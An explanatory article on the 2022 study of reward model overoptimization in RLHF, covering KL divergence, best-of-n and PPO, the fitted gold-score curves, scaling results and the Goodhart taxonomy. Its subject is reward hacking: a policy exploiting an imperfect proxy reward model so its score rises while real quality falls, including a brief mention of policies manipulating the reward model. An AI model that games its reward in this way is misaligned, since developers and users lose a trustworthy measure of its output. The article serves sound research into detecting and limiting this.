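# How the 2022 study of reward model overoptimization became a standard reference

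## Reward models and the problem the study set out to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people like. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict which answer people would pick. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model's predictions are only approximately right, so if the language model trains against them for too long, its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse. This is called overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how overoptimization develops, and their paper has become the usual reference on the subject.

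### From comparisons to a score

RLHF exists because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. Asking people to grade answers on a scale also works poorly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful. Their work at OpenAI was an early application of RLHF to language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models that summarize Reddit posts.

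It starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written summaries. This is the initial policy, "policy" being the term for the model that writes the answers. Hired labelers read a post and two summaries of it and pick the better one. The reward model begins as a copy of the language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the labelers' choices through this formula:

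P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person picks A. If A leads by one point, the predicted chance is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. When the model gives A an 88% chance, the loss is 0.13 if the labeler picks A and 2.1 if the labeler picks B. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of zero.

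The last step is to train the policy to produce answers with high scores. One way is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights over many rounds. In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each finished answer. PPO then makes answers that scored better than expected more likely, and the others less likely. It also keeps each new version of the policy close to the previous one, but over a long run the policy can still end up far from where it began. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of this training for their larger policy, which had 6.7 billion parameters.

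Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Each delivered answer therefore takes n times the work.

### The reward model as a proxy

Both methods optimize the reward model's score, but developers want the approval of the people whose preferences it models. The score is a proxy that is easier to measure than the real objective. It can be quite a good proxy on ordinary summaries. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another. But when people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice,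 a smaller reward model usually scored a reference summary higher after someone added "What should I do?" to the end.

Errors like these do little harm when the reward model only scores typical answers, but optimization changes which answers it scores. The highest-scoring answer out of a thousand may be good, or the reward model may overrate it, and overrating becomes more likely as the search for high scores gets harder. PPO can go further and steer the policy toward kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data, where its scores may mean very little.

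This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin, and the main ideas to Donald Campbell's work on social reforms (1969) and Charles Goodhart's on British monetary policy (1975). The law doesn't specify how much optimization a given reward model can take. Developers need to know this, and finding out requires a measure of optimization.

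### KL divergence and the KL penalty

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a later paper on the same training methods, defines it as a sum over all possible answers:

KL = Σ P(answer) × ln( P(answer) / Q(answer) )

Here P is the probability under the optimized policy and Q is the probability under the initial policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

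*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy case in which a model can give only two answers, A and B, each with probability one half, and the reward model scores A higher. Best-of-2 returns B only when both draws are B, so the probabilities become 75% for A and 25% for B. The KL divergence from the original 50/50 distribution is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats. Best-of-4 returns A about 94% of the time, at 0.46 nats. A policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which further optimization cannot increase. Swapping the two distributions in the 75/25 case gives 0.144 nats instead of 0.131, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense, although papers often call it "KL distance".

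A real policy has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers sample answers from the optimized policy, compute each one's probability under both policies, and average the difference between the two log probabilities.

The square root of KL is often more convenient than KL itself because, for small changes, it grows in proportion to how far the policy has moved. In the toy case, moving from 50/50 to 60/40 gives a KL of 0.020 nats, and moving from 50/50 to 70/30 gives 0.082. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the KL but only doubles its square root, from 0.14 to 0.29. Gao and colleagues call this square root d.

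KL also serves as a brake during training. Most RLHF work subtracts a KL penalty from the reward:

total reward = r − λ × ln( P(answer) / Q(answer) )

The coefficient λ (many papers write β) sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their final policies. At that value, if the trained policy is 7.4 times as likely as the initial one to write some answer, the logarithm of that ratio is 2 and the answer loses 0.1 points. They wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the text within the range that the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with identical settings could end at quite different KL values, and they sometimes adjusted the coefficient during training to hit a chosen target.

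The penalty is no longer standard everywhere. In *Lecture 10* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists recent recipes that omit it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Many newer systems train on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Lambert considers rewards from these checks much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

### What researchers had seen before October 2022

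Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one early reward model, weakening the KL penalty to optimize some of them further, and had labelers compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. A policy at a KL of about 250 nats summarized a man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics with a text that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

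Two years later, at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL for much of training. They reasoned that because nobody had yet optimized the initial policy for reward, a small change to it should alter the reward in proportion to the size of the change, while KL grows with the square of that size. This relationship did not show at what point people would stop agreeing with the score.

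The effect was familiar, and one half of the picture had a rough formula. The other half, human judgment, was missing mostly because it was expensive to measure precisely. If people prefer a policy's answers to a baseline about half the time, 400 comparisons give that rate a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes 2,500 comparisons. A curve with a dozen points would then need 30,000, and repeating it for eight sizes of reward model would need 240,000. The summarization dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released held 64,832 comparisons, and collecting their training data took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Gao and colleagues give the same reason for the gap in the literature, and add that the differences worth detecting are often small.

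Human labels are noisy as well as expensive. In the summarization project, carefully trained and constantly monitored labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Labelers' standards could also drift over a long project, which would distort any curve that took months to collect.

Researchers had already tried to evaluate policies without going back to human labelers. Bai and colleagues, who called direct human checks slow and expensive, split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the model used for training giving higher scores. This method is cheaper than human checks, but both models were trained on the same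 kind of data and may make the same errors, in which case the second would not reveal them. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this and called the experiments inconclusive.

In one 2019 experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labeler with a program, a classifier of positive and negative product reviews that always picked the text it rated more positive. Training with 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as training on the classifier's own ratings. They wanted to find out how many labels such training needs, but a simulated judge can also label any number of answers consistently, at any stage of optimization.

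### "Measuring Goodhart's law"

The study's direct predecessor is *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI post that Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao wrote in April 2022. It treats a deliberately simple case in which the true objective can be measured, and sets aside the concern that human preferences may not capture what matters. It describes any attempt at optimization with two numbers. The average of the true objective over the optimized answers measures how well the optimization went, and the KL divergence measures how much optimization took place.

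For best-of-n sampling, both numbers take little compute to get. Hilton and Gao estimate the average true score by drawing one large batch of answers, ranking it by the proxy, and considering every possible group of n answers within it. This avoids running best-of-n many times, which would waste most of the samples. With four answers and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top-ranked answer ranks higher in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none, so the estimate weights their true scores by 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The same batch can be reused for other values of n, so one round of sampling gives a whole curve.

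The study calculates the KL divergence for best-of-n sampling with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which Stiennon and colleagues had also used. It gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. Beirami and colleagues later proved that the formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, for example, it gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2, but the true value is 0.13 because the same answer can be drawn twice. When repeats are very unlikely, as with long texts and moderate n, the formula is close to exact.

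The formula also shows why best-of-n suits only light optimization, because each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats. Hilton and Gao report that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to decline, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same KL. They warn, however, that "not all nats are equal". At small KL, best-of-n gains more true quality per nat than reinforcement learning does. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at the same average reward, labelers rated the output of the two methods about equally, even though PPO had moved the policy further from its starting point.

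The post supplied measuring tools but no formula for how the true objective rises and falls. In October 2022, Gao, Hilton and John Schulman, first author on the 2017 PPO paper, looked for one in a study at OpenAI. They asked how true quality changes as one optimizes a policy harder against an imperfect reward model, and how the answer depends on the reward model's size, its training data and the optimization method. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large reward model in place of human judges.

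## The experiment, the fitted curves and the findings

Gao and colleagues built their experiment on InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had introduced earlier in 2022 to follow written instructions. That project had already produced prompts for many kinds of task, human-written demonstrations of good answers, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons. The study used this model as the gold reward model. It stayed fixed throughout, and the score it gave an answer counted as the answer's true quality.

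### The gold model in place of the labelers

All the models in the experiment used the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few. It first learned to imitate the human demonstrations in two passes through them. This produced the initial policy, from which KL divergence was measured.

The policy then generated pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way. They held out 10% to test how well a reward model predicts labels it has not seen, which left 90,000 for training.

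They trained proxy reward models on these labels, ranging in size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left two even smaller models out of the results because those models did hardly better than guessing and did not follow the trend of the others. The largest proxy is half the size of the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses this setup, explains that using proxies smaller than the gold model imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

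The labels contain no noise, because the answer that the gold model scores higher is always labeled as better. Under the usual formula for human choices, a person would have only a 55% chance of picking that answer if it scored 0.2 points higher. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random according to such probabilities, but the results were noisier and they did not use them. The proxies therefore learned from cleaner data than human labelers would supply.

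The gold model also made quality much easier to measure. It can score any single answer, so the researchers could average its scores over as many answers as they liked at every stage of optimization.

The experiment measures only one kind of error, the difference between the proxy and the gold model. The gold model also makes errors about what people want, but in the experiment its scores count as correct. When they announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, Gao and colleagues wrote that the mismatch between labels and human intent "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want.

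### Putting the scores on one scale

Reward models have no natural zero point, so Gao and colleagues shifted each one's scores so that the initial policy's answers averaged zero. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A policy with an average gold score of 1 therefore scores one standard deviation above the initial policy. They later decided this division was unnecessary but kept it.

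The proxies' labels show which answer the gold model scored higher but not by how much, so a proxy can learn to treat a slight preference as a near certainty. To correct this, the researchers also multiplied all of a proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on held-out pairs.

The researchers made all these adjustments after the experiments. The timing doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, because shifting or rescaling all the scores doesn't change which answer scores highest. It probably doesn't affect reinforcement learning either, because the training algorithm (Adam) is insensitive to the scale of the loss, though they say slight differences are possible.

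### Optimizing against the proxies

The study optimized the policy in two ways, one of which was reinforcement learning. In those runs, PPO trained the policy to raise its proxy score, with no KL penalty except in one experiment on the penalty itself. The researchers mostly kept PPO's default settings and warned that other settings might produce different trends.

In the best-of-n runs, the policy stayed unchanged and the proxy picked the best of n answers. The study calculated average scores with the single-batch method that Hilton and Gao had described, which first appeared in *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that answers questions using a web browser. *WebGPT* ranked answers with one reward model and evaluated the winners with another, trained on separate data, to allow for overoptimization of the first. In the 2022 study, the proxy ranked the answers and the gold model evaluated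 the winners.

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. The corresponding values of d are 2.43 and 3.16, so sampling 60 times as much moves the policy only 30% further from its starting point.

Because the formula is only an upper bound, Beirami and colleagues worked out how large its error can be. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. To guarantee an error below 0.1 nats at n = 1,000, every answer must have a probability under about 1 in 20 million. At n = 60,000 the limit is about 1 in 72 billion. Short answers can easily exceed these limits. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", they found that the formula clearly overstated the KL at only about 20 samples.

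InstructGPT's prompts call for both long and short answers, so the study probably overstates how far best-of-n moved the policy, and more so at large n. The true curve would then lie somewhat to the left of the published one, with the gold score both rising and starting to fall at lower KL.

### One riddle and up to 30,000 answers

Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the proxy reward model had 12 million.

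| Number of answers (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
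| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer had the highest proxy score among the first ten samples, but by thirty samples a worse answer had scored higher. The highest proxy score cannot fall as n grows, because a larger pool still contains the earlier winner. The gold score of the selected answer jumps up and down, as it does for most individual questions. The paper's curves are smooth only because they average over many questions.

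The last row also shows the limits of using the gold model as a judge. It scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so the policy's answer had improved by the study's definition. The authors said on LessWrong that they had done little qualitative analysis of the answers beyond this example.

### The two curves

For the averaged gold score R, the study found one formula for each method of optimization:

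Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both curves, α sets the initial gain and β sets how strongly optimization later erodes it. Both coefficients differ between methods and can change with the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. Gao and colleagues tentatively connect the two coefficients with different kinds of Goodhart's law.

The best-of-n curve expands to R = αd − βd², a parabola with slope α − 2βd. The slope is zero at d = α/2β, where the score peaks at α²/4β. One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its KL.

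In an invented example with α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the gold score peaks at d = 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, which corresponds to a KL of 5.4 nats or about 630 samples. Its peak value is 0.49/0.6 = 0.82.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.79 |
| 630 | 5.4 | 2.33 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.82 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.71 |

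With these coefficients, the first ten samples provide three quarters of the possible gain, and going from 100 samples to the peak at 630 adds almost nothing. The score then falls slowly, because each further increase in d requires many more samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 8 billion samples per prompt, so using too many samples would mainly waste computing power.

For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd ln d has the slope α − β ln d − β. The slope is zero at the peak, where d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β ln d equals β, so the peak score is βd. R falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is 2.7 times the distance of the peak and 7.4 times its KL.

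With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, which are also invented, the gold score peaks at 1.11 when d = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL of about 55 nats. At twice that KL the score is still 1.02, and it reaches zero at about 400 nats.

The position of this peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small change in β moves it a long way. In the invented reinforcement learning example, reducing β by a tenth moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises its height from 1.11 to 1.39. In the best-of-n example, the same reduction raises the peak by only 11%, from 0.82 to 0.91. A developer who fits β slightly wrong can therefore badly misjudge how long to run reinforcement learning, though the error in the expected score is smaller.

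### How the researchers chose and checked the formulas

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying various expressions on their data and keeping the ones that fitted well, not by deriving them from a theory. A formula chosen this way will match the data it was chosen for, so the real test is whether it predicts new data.

The best-of-n formula passed such a test. The researchers chose it when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the curve. They call this "a true advance prediction". The prediction was fairly demanding because the new data covered a range of KL in which scores fell further. In the invented example above, the curve has barely turned at n = 1,000, and nearly all of the visible decline comes after that point.

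The reinforcement learning formula had an easier test. The researchers estimated α and β from the early part of each run and compared the resulting curve with the later part, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose the shape of the formula. Success in this test shows that the early part of a run contains enough information to estimate the two coefficients if the shape is right. It is weaker evidence that the shape would hold for new runs.

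The shape also has a known defect. As d approaches zero, ln d goes to minus infinity and the slope of the curve becomes infinite, which would mean that the first tiny change to the policy improves it at an unlimited rate. The authors say the formula probably does not hold near the starting point. They tried two alternatives with a finite slope there:

- R = d(α − β ln(1 + d)) starts with a slope of α, but it predicted the later part of the runs substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted number would have added a third coefficient.
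- R = d(α − βd^γ) also needs a third coefficient, γ. The best fits gave γ a small value.

The second result helps to explain the choice of a logarithm. When γ is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ ln d, so the power law gives nearly the same curve as the logarithmic formula, with different coefficients. When γ = 1, it is exactly the best-of-n parabola. So the two formulas in the paper can be seen as the two ends of one family, although the authors do not explain why the methods fall at different ends.

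The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. Plotted against d, it looks almost like a straight line, and Bai and colleagues had earlier reported roughly that relationship. But for best-of-n the line bends slightly downward, and a linear fit did not work well. The formulas for the gold score, with a much smaller β, did no better. When they extended these formulas to higher KL, the predictions were consistently too low. There was also a bend at low KL, and some of the smallest reward models and datasets produced outliers.

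The study's curves describe the gold model's score. Real training has no gold model, and the developer sees only the proxy score, which limits how a developer could use the results. To draw such a curve for a new system, someone would first have to estimate α and β from human judgments or from another simulated judge.

### Larger proxies

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and changed only the size of the proxy. For both methods, policies reached higher gold scores with larger proxies.

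The coefficients also changed smoothly with proxy size. In best-of-n sampling, α and β followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each tenfold increase in the number of parameters changed each by a roughly constant amount. In reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew. With a larger proxy, the policy therefore made about the same initial gain per unit of d but could go further before its answers got worse.

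This regularity makes the results scaling laws. After fitting the trend on several proxies, a researcher can estimate the coefficients for a proxy of another size and calculate its peak score without running the optimization. The sizes in the study span a factor of 1,000, which gives some support for the trend. But the reinforcement learning peak is so sensitive to β that even a modest deviation from the trend could shift it considerably.

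The results for the largest proxies may also be the least reliable. Gao and colleagues note in the ICML version of the paper that the synthetic method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A 3-billion-parameter proxy may make many of the same mistakes as a 6-billion-parameter gold model with the same architecture, and the experiment records no error when both overrate an answer. Some of the improvement with proxy size could therefore come from the proxies becoming more like the gold model, and the improvement might be smaller if people judged the answers.

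### More training data

The researchers studied the effect of data mainly by training a proxy with 12 million parameters on different numbers of comparisons. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of proxy size and data size. More data gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with data size than with proxy size.

Reward models of every size did scarcely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Averaged over model sizes, training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50%. A loss of 0.686 is about what a model would get by assigning a probability of 50.4% to the correct label every time. With 8,000 comparisons, the loss was 0.655, equivalent to 52%. Gold scores after optimization also barely improved with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons,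 but improved steadily above that threshold.

The models did poorly because they had seen too few different comparisons. A small dataset also provides few training steps, so Gao and colleagues checked whether longer training would help by making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. The loss fell only to 0.684 and the gold score did not change. Training on four times as many different comparisons, for the same number of steps, worked substantially better.

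Above the threshold of 2,000 comparisons, larger reward models generally improved faster as data increased, but they did not cross it much earlier than small ones. The authors say that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an artifact of their setup. The threshold is not a safe guide to how many human comparisons a project needs, because the labels here were free of noise, all the models belonged to one family, and the prompts covered a very broad range of tasks. Noise-free labels make learning easier than it is with human labels, while the broad range of tasks probably makes it harder.

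The researchers had also guessed that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons might alone predict how well it withstands optimization. If so, a small model trained on more data and a large model trained on less should do equally well when their losses match. They compared losses with gold scores at n = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for the idea. This relationship would be useful if true, because measuring the loss takes little compute and can be done before any optimization begins.

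### Larger policies

To test whether a larger policy exploits a reward model more effectively, Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. They repeated the reinforcement learning comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and improved less through optimization, but it did not overoptimize more. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL. The difference between proxy and gold scores, which measures how far a policy has exploited the proxy's errors, was also nearly the same for both.

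This surprised the authors, who had thought that the larger policy might peak much earlier or make better use of the same number of training steps. Instead, its KL grew more slowly per step. They suggest that reinforcement learning may merely shift probability among answers the initial policy could already give. A larger policy would then start with a better model of what good human answers look like, without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

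Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the authors call the evidence very preliminary. The larger policy has only five times as many parameters as the smaller one, whereas the proxies varied in size by a factor of 1,000. The authors also judged that neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. The result therefore gives little information about policies far more capable than the model judging them.

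### Reinforcement learning compared with best-of-n

With reinforcement learning, the gold score both rose and fell much more slowly per unit of KL than with best-of-n, partly because of how the methods work. Best-of-n always chooses among answers from the initial policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps therefore gave about four times the KL, or twice its square root, d.

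Reinforcement learning does less harm than best-of-n at a given KL, but this doesn't show that it is safer, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting quality. If a policy learned to write "large" wherever it used to write "big", its KL would rise, while the gold and proxy scores might stay the same. Changing a few crucial words could instead affect the scores a lot while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works well for tracking one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Correcting the error in the best-of-n formula would widen the gap between the two methods if best-of-n used less KL than the formula gives.

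The curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, which both methods directly optimize. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger increase in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaks higher. Reinforcement learning was therefore the better method in this experiment for a developer who could afford the training and knew when to stop. However, the higher peak comes from averages in a single setup, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" does not explain it.

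### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty leads to better answers by running PPO with penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each.

At any given KL, the gold score was about the same with or without a KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, so in this experiment it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

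The proxy score, by contrast, was higher for policies with a penalty than for policies without one at the same KL, so the proxy overrated the penalized policies more. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

A reader on LessWrong pointed out that this combination is odd. If the proxy scores differ, then training with a penalty must have produced different policies from early stopping, and the gold model just happened to score them equally. The authors replied that they had no good explanation. One guess was that a penalized run takes many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the policy exploits the proxy further during those steps. They also said they had based their claim of equivalence on seeing the gold curves overlap in a plot, and had not measured how similar the policies were.

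Gao, Schulman and Hilton are more cautious about this finding than about any other in the paper. It had not appeared with some other hyperparameters, although it did recur in other environments. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slows the growth of KL even when the explicit penalty is zero. The researchers do not know why this seems to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty does.

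The experiment showed no improvement in quality from a KL penalty at the same KL, but this does not mean the penalty is useless in practice. Early stopping works only if someone knows when to stop, which is hard to tell without a gold model. A penalized run at least settles at some KL instead of drifting further.

### A prediction for repeated retraining

The experiments so far kept the proxy reward model fixed while the policy changed. Developers can instead collect new comparisons of the optimized policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and continue, as Bai and colleagues had done at Anthropic. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they used their reinforcement learning formula to calculate what it might achieve.

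The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that α and β stay the same in every round. The second is that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a total distance d from its starting point. The gain in one round is then

(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k))

Adding up k equal rounds cancels the k in front, and ln(d/k) equals ln d − ln k. The final gold score is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

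Retraining over k rounds adds βd ln k to the score from a single round covering the same distance. In the invented example with α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, one round to d = 7.4 gives a score of 1.11. Splitting that distance into two rounds would give 1.88, and four would give 2.65. The score improves because the logarithm restarts in each round, before it grows large enough to cancel the gain. The term αd does not change, so retraining would not repair any loss already reflected in a lower α.

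Neither assumption is secure. The first is uncertain because a new reward model learns from a different policy's answers, and the experiments don't show that its coefficients would match the old one's. The second has some support, since d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps within a single run. But if a new reward model moves the policy in a different direction, the total distance will be shorter than the sum of the distances covered in each round.

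The formula must also fail when k is very large. With 1,000 rounds, the invented example would reach a gold score 8.8 standard deviations above the initial policy without moving any further from it. Each round would then cover a distance of less than 0.01, where the reinforcement learning curve is unrealistically steep. The authors recognize that there must be a maximum number of rounds and a minimum distance for each. They leave finding that minimum and checking the assumptions to further research.

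The prediction therefore follows from the fitted curve and two untested assumptions, and is not one of the study's empirical findings. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining with a simulated judge. Overoptimization generally decreased, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Their most reliable variant reset the policy to its starting point at the beginning of every round, so its distances did not add up as the formula requires.

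## How the paper used the four Goodhart categories

The fitted curves describe how far the gold score rises and falls but do not explain why. In section 4.2 of the preprint, Gao and colleagues looked for explanations in an existing list of four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail. They discussed each in turn and linked two of them to the coefficients α and β.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

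The list comes from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In December 2017 he published a forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which argues that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave the four simple mathematical models and divided some of them into subtypes. Garrabrant's post illustrates each one with basketball:

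- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who may be only 6'3".
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme values of the proxy no longer go with the goal as ordinary values do. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes up a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. A person who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.
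- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with other goals exploits the proxy. Hopeful players lie about their height.

Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four kinds and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four often occur together.

### Noise and the regressional formula

For the regressional kind, Gao and colleagues used a simple model in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise:

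proxy = gold + noise

An answer with a high proxy score is then probably a good answer, but it has probably also had lucky noise. The expected gold score, given the proxy score, is

E[gold | proxy] = E[gold] + (proxy − E[gold] − E[noise]) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

Here E is an average and Var is a variance. If both averages are zero, the expected gold score is the proxy score times the fraction at the end. When gold and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a proxy gain of 2 means an expected gold gain of 1. The expected gold gain would be 1.5 if the noise variance were a third of the gold variance, and 0.5 if it were three times the gold variance. Gao and colleagues interpret the fraction as the share of the optimization that improves the answers, while the rest only selects lucky noise.

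The proof covers two cases. In one, gold and noise both follow normal distributions. The best prediction of gold from proxy is then a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the proxy. The covariance equals Var(gold), because the noise is independent of gold, and the proxy's variance is Var(gold) + Var(noise), so the slope is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). For example, suppose both variances are 1 and the proxy score is 2. Gold and noise are then 2.7 times as likely to contribute 1 each as they are to contribute 2 and 0, or 0 and 2.

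The other case allows noise of any shape, as long as it stays within a narrow range and the gold scores are normally distributed. Far above the average, slightly worse answers are more common than slightly better ones, so among answers with the same high proxy score, noise has raised the scores of more answers than it has lowered. The proof approximates the distribution of gold scores with a straight line across the narrow range and gives the same formula, with an error that becomes negligible as the range shrinks.

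In this model, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, because the fraction always lies between 0 and 1. With equal variances of 1, the best of 10 answers has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average gold score of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between the scores grows, but the gold score keeps rising. Garrabrant advises picking the option with the highest proxy value in this situation.

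In the experiment, however, gold scores eventually fell while proxy scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart was involved. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause.

The formula can fail if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, showed that very high proxy scores then come mostly from huge errors rather than from good answers. Mild selection raises the average true value, but harder selection brings it back down to the average for unselected answers. It cannot fall below that level as long as the noise is independent, because a better answer always has at least as good a chance of reaching any given proxy score.

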